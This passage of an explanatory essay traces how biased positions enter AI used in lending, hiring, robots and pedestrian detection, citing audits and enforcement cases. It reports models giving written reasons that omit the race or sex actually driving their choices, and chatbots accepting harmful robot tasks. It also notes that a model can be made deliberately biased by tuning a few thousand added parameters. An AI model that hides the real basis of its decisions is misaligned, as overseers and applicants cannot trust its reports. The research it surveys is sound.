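The fourth model in the neighbourhood experiment, Mistral 7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons when it denied the minority-neighbourhood version. A version of Llama adapted for finance more often cited credit history as a reason for denying applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information. This could matter because rejected borrowers use the stated reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again.

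Instructions to be fair were also less reliable than in the earlier experiment. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. The missing credit scores may also have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The results don't show how the much larger commercial models of late 2026 would behave.

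A model can approve Black and white applicants at equal rates and still have racial associations. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the difference between Black and white names grew as Gemma 3 processed an application, even though this difference didn't affect the answer. When they amplified the difference and added it back at a sensitive stage, nearly all the decisions flipped. Pushing in one direction worked much better than pushing in the other, and the effective direction differed between models. They could also make Gemma 3 consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers added to a model with about 12 billion. Someone who wanted to bias such a model deliberately could build on the associations it already has.

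### Rules that lenders wrote down

For much of the twentieth century, people could exclude a group from credit openly, in writing. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Its surveyors treated the presence of Black residents as a reason for a low grade. The Federal Housing Administration also instructed valuers, in its underwriting manual, to consider an area's racial make-up. Historians disagree about how much the Corporation's maps changed lending, but *redlining* takes its name from them. The term now covers any refusal to lend in an area because of who lives there. The Fair Housing Act outlawed the practice in 1968.

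If a lender redlined postcode 2 to keep out group Y, it would approve exactly the same people as the lender with the 10% cut-off, so no one could tell the two apart from their approvals alone. Investigators of historical redlining can find the aim in the manual, but a modern lender with the same aim would have good reason to leave it out of its documents and use a model's output as the justification (the masking described earlier).

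Automated lending still uses written rules in the form of *knockout rules*, which reject an applicant who fails one test, regardless of the rest of the application. Many have nothing to do with race. *Algorithms as Shadow Regulation*, a study of 30 million home-purchase applications, found that denials jump by 7.5 percentage points when an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income. The jump appears with Fannie Mae's underwriting software but not with Freddie Mac's, so it probably reflects a choice about the rule rather than a sudden change in borrowers. The study estimates that the threshold diverts 40,000 households a year into more expensive loans. Whoever sets a cut-off like this does so deliberately, but may not intend any unequal effect it has on different groups.

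### The Earnest settlement

The student lender Earnest Operations faced allegations about both a statistical input and a knockout rule. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the company would pay $2.5 million and change its practices. The office's settlement agreement with the company, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details. Earnest admitted no violation and denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

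The first allegation concerned student loan refinancing. Earnest's early model was a scorecard. Staff chose its inputs and decided how much each should count, and applicants with better total scores got better interest rates. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a school's former students default on their loans. The office alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. As with the postcode earlier, applicants gained or lost because of what other people from the same place did.

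The other allegation concerned applicants who were not US citizens. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected any of them who lacked at least a green card, the document that shows permanent residence. It did this before they had completed a full application and without assessing whether they could repay.

Somebody clearly chose to exclude people without green cards, but it is less clear that anyone chose to exclude people by national origin, the trait that US credit law protects. A lender could argue that it is harder to collect from someone who may have to leave the country, and federal rules let lenders consider immigration status for that purpose. The office alleged only that the automatic rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. So although the rule was explicit, the claim was about its effects, and it was made under the federal rules in force before their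 2026 change.

The office alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that both practices were unfair or deceptive. The position was tolerated if Earnest knew that the school figure hurt Black and Hispanic applicants and kept it, and unintended if Earnest didn't know but should have. According to the office, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, so it may not have had results showing the harm.

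The office also described how human judgements could have passed into later software. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest then allegedly built a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, prejudice could have entered the new model as it did at St George's, where a programmer tuned the admissions software to match the selectors' decisions.

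Rejected applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. Staff chose the official reason for each rejection from a drop-down menu that, at various times, left out some of the educational inputs. If the real reason wasn't on the list, they picked another. Earnest's policy also required staff to certify that new lending criteria complied with its fair-lending rules, but its compliance officer never received a written certification.

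Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the school default rate, a school-rank input and the green-card rule. It must test its models and knockout rules every year, keep records of each decision for four years, and let employees report concerns about bias without punishment. These measures don't require anyone to determine what Earnest's staff intended.

There is some evidence that cases like this change what lenders do. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied US fair-lending actions from 1991 to 2023. After settlements over discrimination against Black borrowers, the lenders involved cut their denial rates for Black applicants enough to offset the earlier gap with their competitors. Other banks in the same cities changed their approval decisions too.

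### The Apple Card inquiry

An earlier, more famous complaint had a different result. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, so the New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's records and analysed its decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Partners who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

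Goldman Sachs had a programme for checking its model for prohibited inputs and unequal effects, which Earnest allegedly lacked. It could also explain each disputed decision when the regulator asked. It had not explained these decisions to customers, but the law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit. The regulator criticised the poor customer service and lack of transparency, which had helped make an explainable difference look like a hidden preference.

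The inquiry is strong evidence against a secret rule that gave women lower limits, but weaker evidence that the model estimated women's risk accurately. Coots and colleagues point out that if a model never uses gender, comparing people with identical inputs will show no effect of gender, even if the model overestimates women's risk. To find that error, an examiner also has to compare how women and men repaid.

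## How do harmful positions get into hiring tools?

Lenders eventually find out whether borrowers repaid, but employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done, and they often have little more than managers' opinions of the people they hired. Developers of hiring software therefore tend to train it on earlier human choices, such as which advertisements people clicked on or whom recruiters shortlisted. Several pieces of software may handle one application, and each can pick up a harmful position from a different set of choices.

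### From the advertisement to the interview

Software can affect who applies for a job by deciding who sees the advertisement. A social network that sells advertising typically estimates how likely each user is to click, then multiplies that by what the advertiser will pay for a click. Suppose an employer offers $1 a click and the network, based on past clicks on similar jobs, expects 2% of men and 1% of women to click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If another advertiser offers 1.5 cents to reach anybody, the network shows the job to men only. The women don't appear in the employer's records, because they never applied.

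Once applications arrive, matching software compares each résumé with the job description. Many newer versions use an *embedding model*, a language model that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Developers train it on pairs of texts so that related texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get different ones. The software scales each vector to length 1, then scores a résumé r against a job description d by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results: sim(r, d) = ⟨v_r, v_d⟩. Even if the employer's past decisions play no part in this, the model can still carry associations from the text it learned from.

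A ranking model then orders the applicants who remain. Some ranking models are classifiers trained on past hiring decisions or review scores, like the first company's model. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to act as recruiters, so their positions can also come from post-training or the prompt. Many employers may buy the same product, as they do from Workday, which faces a class action over its screening software. An applicant may then encounter the same harmful position in the software at one company after another.

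Some employers use software to score recorded interviews. It typically transcribes the answers and predicts the rating a human interviewer would have given. If past interviewers gave lower ratings to people with a regional accent, the software can learn to do the same from how they sound or the phrases they use. Mistakes in transcribing that accent would cause a similar harm even if the interviewers had been fair.

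Small gaps compound across these stages. If one group passes each of four stages at 90% of another group's rate, its members pass all four at about 66% (0.9⁴) of the other group's rate.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

A well-known accident in hiring software happened at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that drew on five people familiar with the project, describes a team that had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (Recruiter, 2018) reports that the team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

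By 2015 the team had realised that the tool wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges and to anyone whose résumé included the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Reuters also reported that the tool favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman explains for the American Civil Liberties Union that software looking for résumés like the old ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. In a simplified, invented example, the software scores a résumé by adding log(p/q) for each word, where p is the share of past engineers' résumés that contain the word and q is the share of all résumés that do. If "women's" appears on 0.2% of the engineers' résumés and 2% of all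 résumés, the word adds log(0.1), which divides the candidate's estimated odds of fitting in by ten, even though the calculation uses no information about how well anyone did the job.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but the models could still find other ways to sort candidates by sex. In the simplified version, this is because every other word that differs between men's and women's résumés keeps its score. Privacy International, in *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, dates the end of the project to early 2017. Arab News noted in its version of the Reuters report that the technology was also returning results almost at random. This detail is often left out, but it gave Amazon a commercial reason to give up as well as a moral one.

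Nobody seems to have wanted the tool to reject women, so the position was unintended. After 2015, the position is harder to place in the grid, because the people responsible knew about the problem but were trying to remove it.

### Names and résumé matching

An employer could avoid Amazon's mistake by using a model that wasn't trained on its hiring records. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such embedding models. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and varied the first name on each résumé, using names that people associate with Black or white men or women. For each job, they kept the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity scores and checked whether the groups appeared equally often.

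In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, white names did significantly better in 85.1% of cases and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. In all 27 tests that compared Black men's names with white men's names, the white men's names did better.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black one. Even a small shift in a score can matter, because the employer keeps only the top of the list. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the employer keeps the top 10% of all applicants, about 11.7% of the higher-scoring group and 8.2% of the other get through, so a member of the higher-scoring group is over 40% more likely to be picked.

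Wilson and Caliskan's results depended on which names they used. To imitate a real pool of applicants, they first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in only 22.2%. The models seem to have partly favored common names. Black applicants could still lose out in practice because their names are rarer on average. Rarity would then be a proxy for race, but white applicants with unusual names could lose out too.

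### Why newer studies find the opposite bias

Wilson and Caliskan's result fits the usual expectation that AI copies old prejudices, but tests of chat models have increasingly found gaps in the other direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent test, used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies. The researchers invented 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or white name, and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

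The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Economists found a similar gap of 1.6 points when they sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women, with a gap of 5.8 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

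Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the change. They think GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced patterns in its pre-training text, developers of later models trained against such patterns and overcorrected, and some of the newest models have ended up close to neutral. This is plausible and might explain why Wilson and Caliskan's models behaved differently, since developers had tuned those mainly to match texts rather than to act as assistants. But Gao and colleagues didn't test any model before and after post-training, and their panel contains only one model from before 2024. The panel also ends in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

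If the explanation is right, the newer gap is an accidental result of developers deliberately training their models not to discriminate. Probably nobody chose this preference, but a developer that has seen these results and leaves its model alone is tolerating it. Gao and colleagues point out that a screener favouring either group fails to treat applicants equally.

A hiring tool's bias depends on its prompt as well as its model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first had models read real information technology résumés with different names attached. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and the gaps between names were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers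 page.

When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

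The diversity language on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to cause the gaps, which stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. Instructions not to discriminate don't seem to set the direction of the gaps either, since Gao and colleagues used no such instructions and still mostly found gaps in the same direction. The direction probably comes from the models' training, while the surrounding text affects how large the gaps are. No one has yet explained why a company description has so large an effect.

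Even this account is too simple for some models. In Gao and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names. In the credit experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the same model denied more applications when the applicant lived in a minority neighbourhood. The tasks differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a model can favour a group when a name signals it and penalise the same group when an address does. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another audit, compared résumés with and without names and found that some models marked the named ones down while others marked them up. On one weak résumé, a version of Google's Gemini marked down Black, Hispanic and white names alike, which an audit that only compared the groups with each other could have missed.

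None of this shows that human recruiters are fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening with a simple language model cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds. Employers should compare a hiring tool with their current recruiters, but many have never measured how those recruiters treat different groups.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

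A model's explanation of a biased hiring decision may not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed the model's decision. The written reasoning for those decisions contained ordinary professional grounds and no mention of either trait.

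Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

What worked better was changing the model's internal activity, which at each step is also a vector. Karvonen and Marks averaged the vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction u, of length 1, that carries information about race. For any vector v, the quantity ⟨v, u⟩ measures where the text falls along that direction. They then replaced v with

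v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Since u has length 1, ⟨v′, u⟩ always equals b, so every applicant ends up at the same point along the race direction. They did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the college effect, even though Karvonen and Marks had built it from texts that had nothing to do with colleges, which is fairly good evidence that the models had been inferring race. Two models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, but one lost 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can't usually make this edit, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

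A model can also affect a decision by writing the summary that a recruiter reads. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples of summaries whose wording changed with the candidate's name. GPT-4o mini credited one candidate for a scientific job with "project management, and system implementation" and the other with "user consultation". A recruiter who sees only one summary has no way to notice the difference. The examples come from pairs chosen for their large differences, so they don't show how common the problem is.

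### Preferences for machine-written résumés

One of the largest preferences in hiring models is for résumés the model wrote itself, which has no direct connection to race or sex. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés written before chatbots became common, had seven language models rewrite them, and then asked the models to choose between versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

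Xu and colleagues attribute models' preference for résumés they wrote themselves to the models recognising their own writing. Telling the models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining their votes with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own résumés over human-written ones, but it didn't consistently prefer them to other models' résumés. GPT-4o's preference may therefore be more for polished machine prose in general than for its own.

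If older applicants use chatbots less often, a hiring tool that prefers machine-written prose would be using a proxy for age, even though the law doesn't protect people who write their own résumés as a group. An audit based on names wouldn't find this bias.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared how models rated versions of the same résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models rated the sceptical version lowest, even though it was professional in tone and stressed checking AI's work and keeping people accountable. An employer using such a model could unknowingly screen out the careful staff it wants.

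### People who follow the software

Many employers have a person make the final choice, partly as a safeguard against such errors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. In most rounds, the researchers also showed participants recommendations, biased to different degrees, that supposedly came from an AI system.

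Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, when the software recommended only white candidates, participants chose mostly white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they did so about 9% of the time. Participants also closely matched milder bias, which the researchers set at levels they had measured in real embedding models. For the same jobs, the software favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

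The experiment probably overstates how readily recruiters follow biased recommendations. The participants weren't necessarily recruiters and had nothing at stake, and because the candidates were equally good, following the software didn't mean choosing a worse one. The experiment didn't test whether people would follow a biased recommendation against a clearly better candidate. Still, recruiters often have to choose between similarly good candidates, and someone who sees one recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. If the employer later trains a new model on these choices, they will appear in the data as human judgements.

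### The iTutorGroup case

The second company in the opening example, whose code rejects everyone over 55, closely resembles a real one, iTutorGroup. This set of three linked companies hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup for age discrimination. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

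An applicant named Wendy Pincus exposed the rule by applying twice. She first gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive's report on the EEOC's complaint. The EEOC alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

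iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be paid to applicants the software had rejected in March and April 2020. Split equally among 200 people, that would be $1,825 each before tax. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) forbids the company from screening US tutors by age or sex, or asking for their date of birth before offering them a job. The company had already stopped hiring in the United States, but if it resumes, it must train its staff, contact the rejected applicants and interview those who reapply (EEOC, 2023).

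iTutorGroup denied all the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law wouldn't protect. The court docket, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, reproduces, shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the rejected applications later. They settled before the second stage, so the case never established who set the ages or why. The two ages match the retirement ages that China then set for men and for women in office jobs. Someone may simply have copied a familiar rule, but that would still be a choice to exclude people by age and sex.

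Many reports called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, objects in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that rejecting people by their date of birth requires no AI. This is right, and it helps explain why the rule was so easy to expose. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs, so when Pincus changed one input and the result changed, that input was almost certainly the reason.

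She would have found out very little about a learned bias from the same experiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in about 4% and only the Black applicant in about 2%, so even a pair with different results could easily have suggested a bias in the wrong direction. At these rates, an investigator would need roughly a thousand pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Even then, changing the company description in the prompt could alter the result.

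Pincus's test worked because the rule was fixed and crude, but a deliberate position doesn't have to be either. An employer that wanted the same result today could leave the date of birth off the form and tell a language model to prefer people who "grew up with digital technology". Some older applicants would still get through, and an applicant who changed her graduation year and reapplied might well get the same answer.

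## How do harmful positions get into robots and self-driving cars?

A robot can turn a score straight into a movement. It may serve one person and skip another, or fail to brake, within seconds of its camera taking a picture. Hiring software produces the same kind of score, or a shortlist, but a recruiter has a chance to question it before rejecting anyone.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

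Many robots now depend on a *vision-language model*, which learns from pictures and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an early and influential example. It turns a picture and a caption each into a vector, much as résumé-matching software does with two texts. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the internet so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

Suppose someone tells a hospital robot to take a tray to the doctor, and the two people in view are a man and a woman wearing the same clothes. The software compares the vector for "doctor" with the vector for each person's picture. If the internet captions it was trained on used the word more often for men, the man might score 0.27 and the woman 0.26. The robot has to choose one person, so even this very weak association is enough to make it take the tray to the man, and probably the next tray too.

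Developers also use language models as planners. A method called SayCan starts with a list of actions π that the robot can perform, each with a short description l_π. Given an instruction i and the robot's current situation s, the software picks the action with the highest value of

p(c_π | s, l_π) × p(l_π | i).

The first factor is the estimated chance that the robot will complete the action. The second comes from the language model and measures how well a description of the action fits as a continuation of the instruction. If someone asks for something to eat, "pick up the soup" might score only 0.2 for success, because the tin is out of reach, and 0.7 for language, which multiply to 0.14. "Pick up the apple" might score 0.9 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.54, so the robot fetches the apple. Any association the language model learned from its text can influence the robot's choice through the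 second factor.

Newer *vision-language-action models* combine these steps in one network, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on internet pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A robot's position can therefore come from internet data that has nothing to do with robots.

### Blocks with faces

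In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested whether CLIPort, a published program that uses CLIP to control a robot arm, acts on stereotypes. In a simulation, they put two blocks on a table beside an empty box. Each block had a person's photograph on every side, taken from a set of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. They then gave the arm a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands, some neutral and others naming occupations, religions or slurs.

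Across all the commands, the arm packed about 49% of the blocks with men's faces and 42% of those with women's. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 37.5%, and highest for white and Asian men, at about 49%. Some commands also led to stereotyped choices. After adjusting for how often the arm packed white men's faces, Hundt and colleagues found that it chose Black men about 10% more often when the command was for a "criminal" than for a "person", and Latino men about 10% more often when it was for a "janitor". It chose women of every group less often for "doctor".

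A photograph can't show whether someone is a criminal or a doctor, so the best response to most of these commands was to do nothing. The arm left both blocks alone in only 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have left them alone every time.

The researchers count any statistically significant difference between groups as a stereotype. That definition is broad, because with over a million trials even gaps of less than a percentage point were significant. But the gap between Black women and white men was about 11 points, which is large enough to matter. It is less clear how closely the task resembles real work, because few people will ask a robot to sort photographs. The researchers suggest closer cases, such as a child asking a toy robot for the "doctor" doll, or a warehouse robot handling packages with faces on them.

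The position most likely came from CLIP, which CLIPort's developers left unchanged while they trained the arm on ordinary objects. OpenAI had warned that any deployed use of CLIP was out of scope, partly because its behaviour varied so much with the categories people gave it. Among the robotics papers using CLIP that Hundt and colleagues reviewed, only CLIPort's mentioned the possibility of unchecked bias, in an appendix. That warning was general and didn't show that the developers knew of this particular problem, so the arm's position was probably still unintended. Anyone who built on the same program after 2022 without fixing it would be tolerating the position.

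### Robots that rely on language models

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) examined how language models choose a robot's actions. They used SayCan's method with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open model Mistral 7B, but no physical robot. The prompts described a robot's job and a person, and the model gave a probability for each possible response. They assumed that the robot could perform every action equally well, so the choice depended only on the language model.

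GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people low on trust as partners in factory work. When asked to choose someone to cook dinner, it almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. Mistral's top choice of facial expression on meeting a Jewish or Muslim person was disgust. In the role of a security guard, it gave Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people at least a 70% probability of being "high risk".

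Some results went the other way. Both models often gave white and able-bodied people the lowest priority for rescue. Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" occupant would have a dirty room, but not a "Romani" occupant. Many Romani people consider "Gypsy" a slur.

A developer could avoid much of this by not telling the model about a person's religion or disability. Azeem and colleagues reply that some robot designs deliberately use such traits, and that other robots could learn them from conversation or from software that analyses camera images. That seems right, although their prompts also forced the models to judge people on little besides these traits.

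The same study tested four chatbots that were available in December 2023. The researchers described a robot with a camera and arms, then asked whether each of 31 harmful tasks was acceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten; ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight; Google's Gemini accepted three; and Microsoft's Copilot accepted one. All four accepted moving a mobility aid away from its user without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

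Azeem and colleagues judged all four models unsafe because they treat a single dangerous failure as enough to stop a deployment, much as aircraft makers do before a test flight. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to put a model in a robot but poor for comparing models, especially since the researchers ran each prompt only once. They also counted it as a failure when a chatbot rated a harmful task feasible, as ChatGPT did for 17 tasks, but someone can think a theft is feasible without agreeing to commit it.

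Those chatbots are now several generations old, and repeats of either experiment on current robot models are hard to find. Related work suggests that the underlying associations have lasted. Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, used a model of the same general type as CLIP to compare 220 photographs of faces with 150 statements about work and activities. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) tested a vision-language model that chose a robot's path through a building, and found that the choice could depend on personal details in the request, such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian". Outside robotics, Alexander, Li and Licamele (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday decisions in which language models showed significant bias. These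 studies make it unlikely that the problem has vanished, but they don't show how often a current robot would act on such biases.

The problem may persist partly because nobody treats fixing it as their job. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that model developers and application builders tend to leave fairness to each other.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

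A self-driving car uses a *pedestrian detector* to find people so that it can avoid them. The detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image. To test it, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew, usually by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If the detector's box is the right size but a quarter of its width too far to the left, the result is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. This counts as a detection under the common standard of 0.5, but not under a stricter standard of 0.75.

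The measured gap in detection between skin tones depends heavily on how closely a detector's box must fit the person. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on American street images. They measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding people and penalises it for false boxes. When boxes had to fit closely, the average was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When a looser fit was accepted, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

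*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the looser standard on a larger set of images from the same collection. The eight detectors it tested missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. Three detectors had a statistically significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often.

Most people heard about the result from the first version of the study, a gap of about 7.5 points against darker-skinned people, which appeared in news stories such as IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*. The revised version no longer supports that figure. Wilson and colleagues' strict result still stands, but it depends on only 100 darker-skinned people, and by their own cautious estimate, the score for that group could be wrong by 17 points. They calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take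 about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

Wilson and colleagues also looked for causes. The gap under the strict standard grew slightly when they excluded people who were partly hidden, and the gap was similar in daylight, so neither obstruction nor darkness explained it. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, and ordinary training weights every error equally, so errors on the larger group have more influence. When the researchers tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people, one detector's score for that group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%. But its score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so most of the gap remained.

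The evidence on age is much stronger. All eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children significantly more often than adults. On average, they missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look small in images, but they showed only that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. The Next Web (2023) quoted another explanation, that the training images are skewed towards lighter-skinned adults. The two explanations call for different fixes, because adding pictures of children would correct skewed data but wouldn't give a detector more detail to work with. Comparing children with adults who look equally small would help to separate the two explanations. Missing a child is no less serious if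 the cause is size, since a nearby child can look as small as a distant adult while leaving a car much less time to brake.

Posture and lighting also affect how well detectors find pedestrians. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied nearly 195,000 images of pedestrians and found that detectors did worse on people with their legs together, with straight elbows or in side view, which is typical of someone crossing the road. Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. At night, Li and colleagues' detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, but there was no real gap by day. Differences in posture or clothing could produce gaps like this even if the detector had learned nothing about sex.

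Nobody has shown that commercial cars have the same gaps. In Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color*, the driverless taxi company Waymo objected that its cars use more than cameras. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, replied in effect that manufacturers keep their software secret but usually build on the same open-source systems. Both points are reasonable, and only the companies have the data to determine whether their cars have these gaps.

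### Tesla's rolling stop

These detection gaps all appear to be unintended, but Tesla deliberately built its "rolling stop" function. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, from October 2020 the function let cars with a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software pass through all-way stops, where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

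The driver first had to enable the function in the settings. The car also had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected near the junction. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

Traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty, although many human drivers ignore this. Tesla's engineers had evidently thought about the danger, and they deliberately and openly traded some legal compliance for convenience, within limits they set. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

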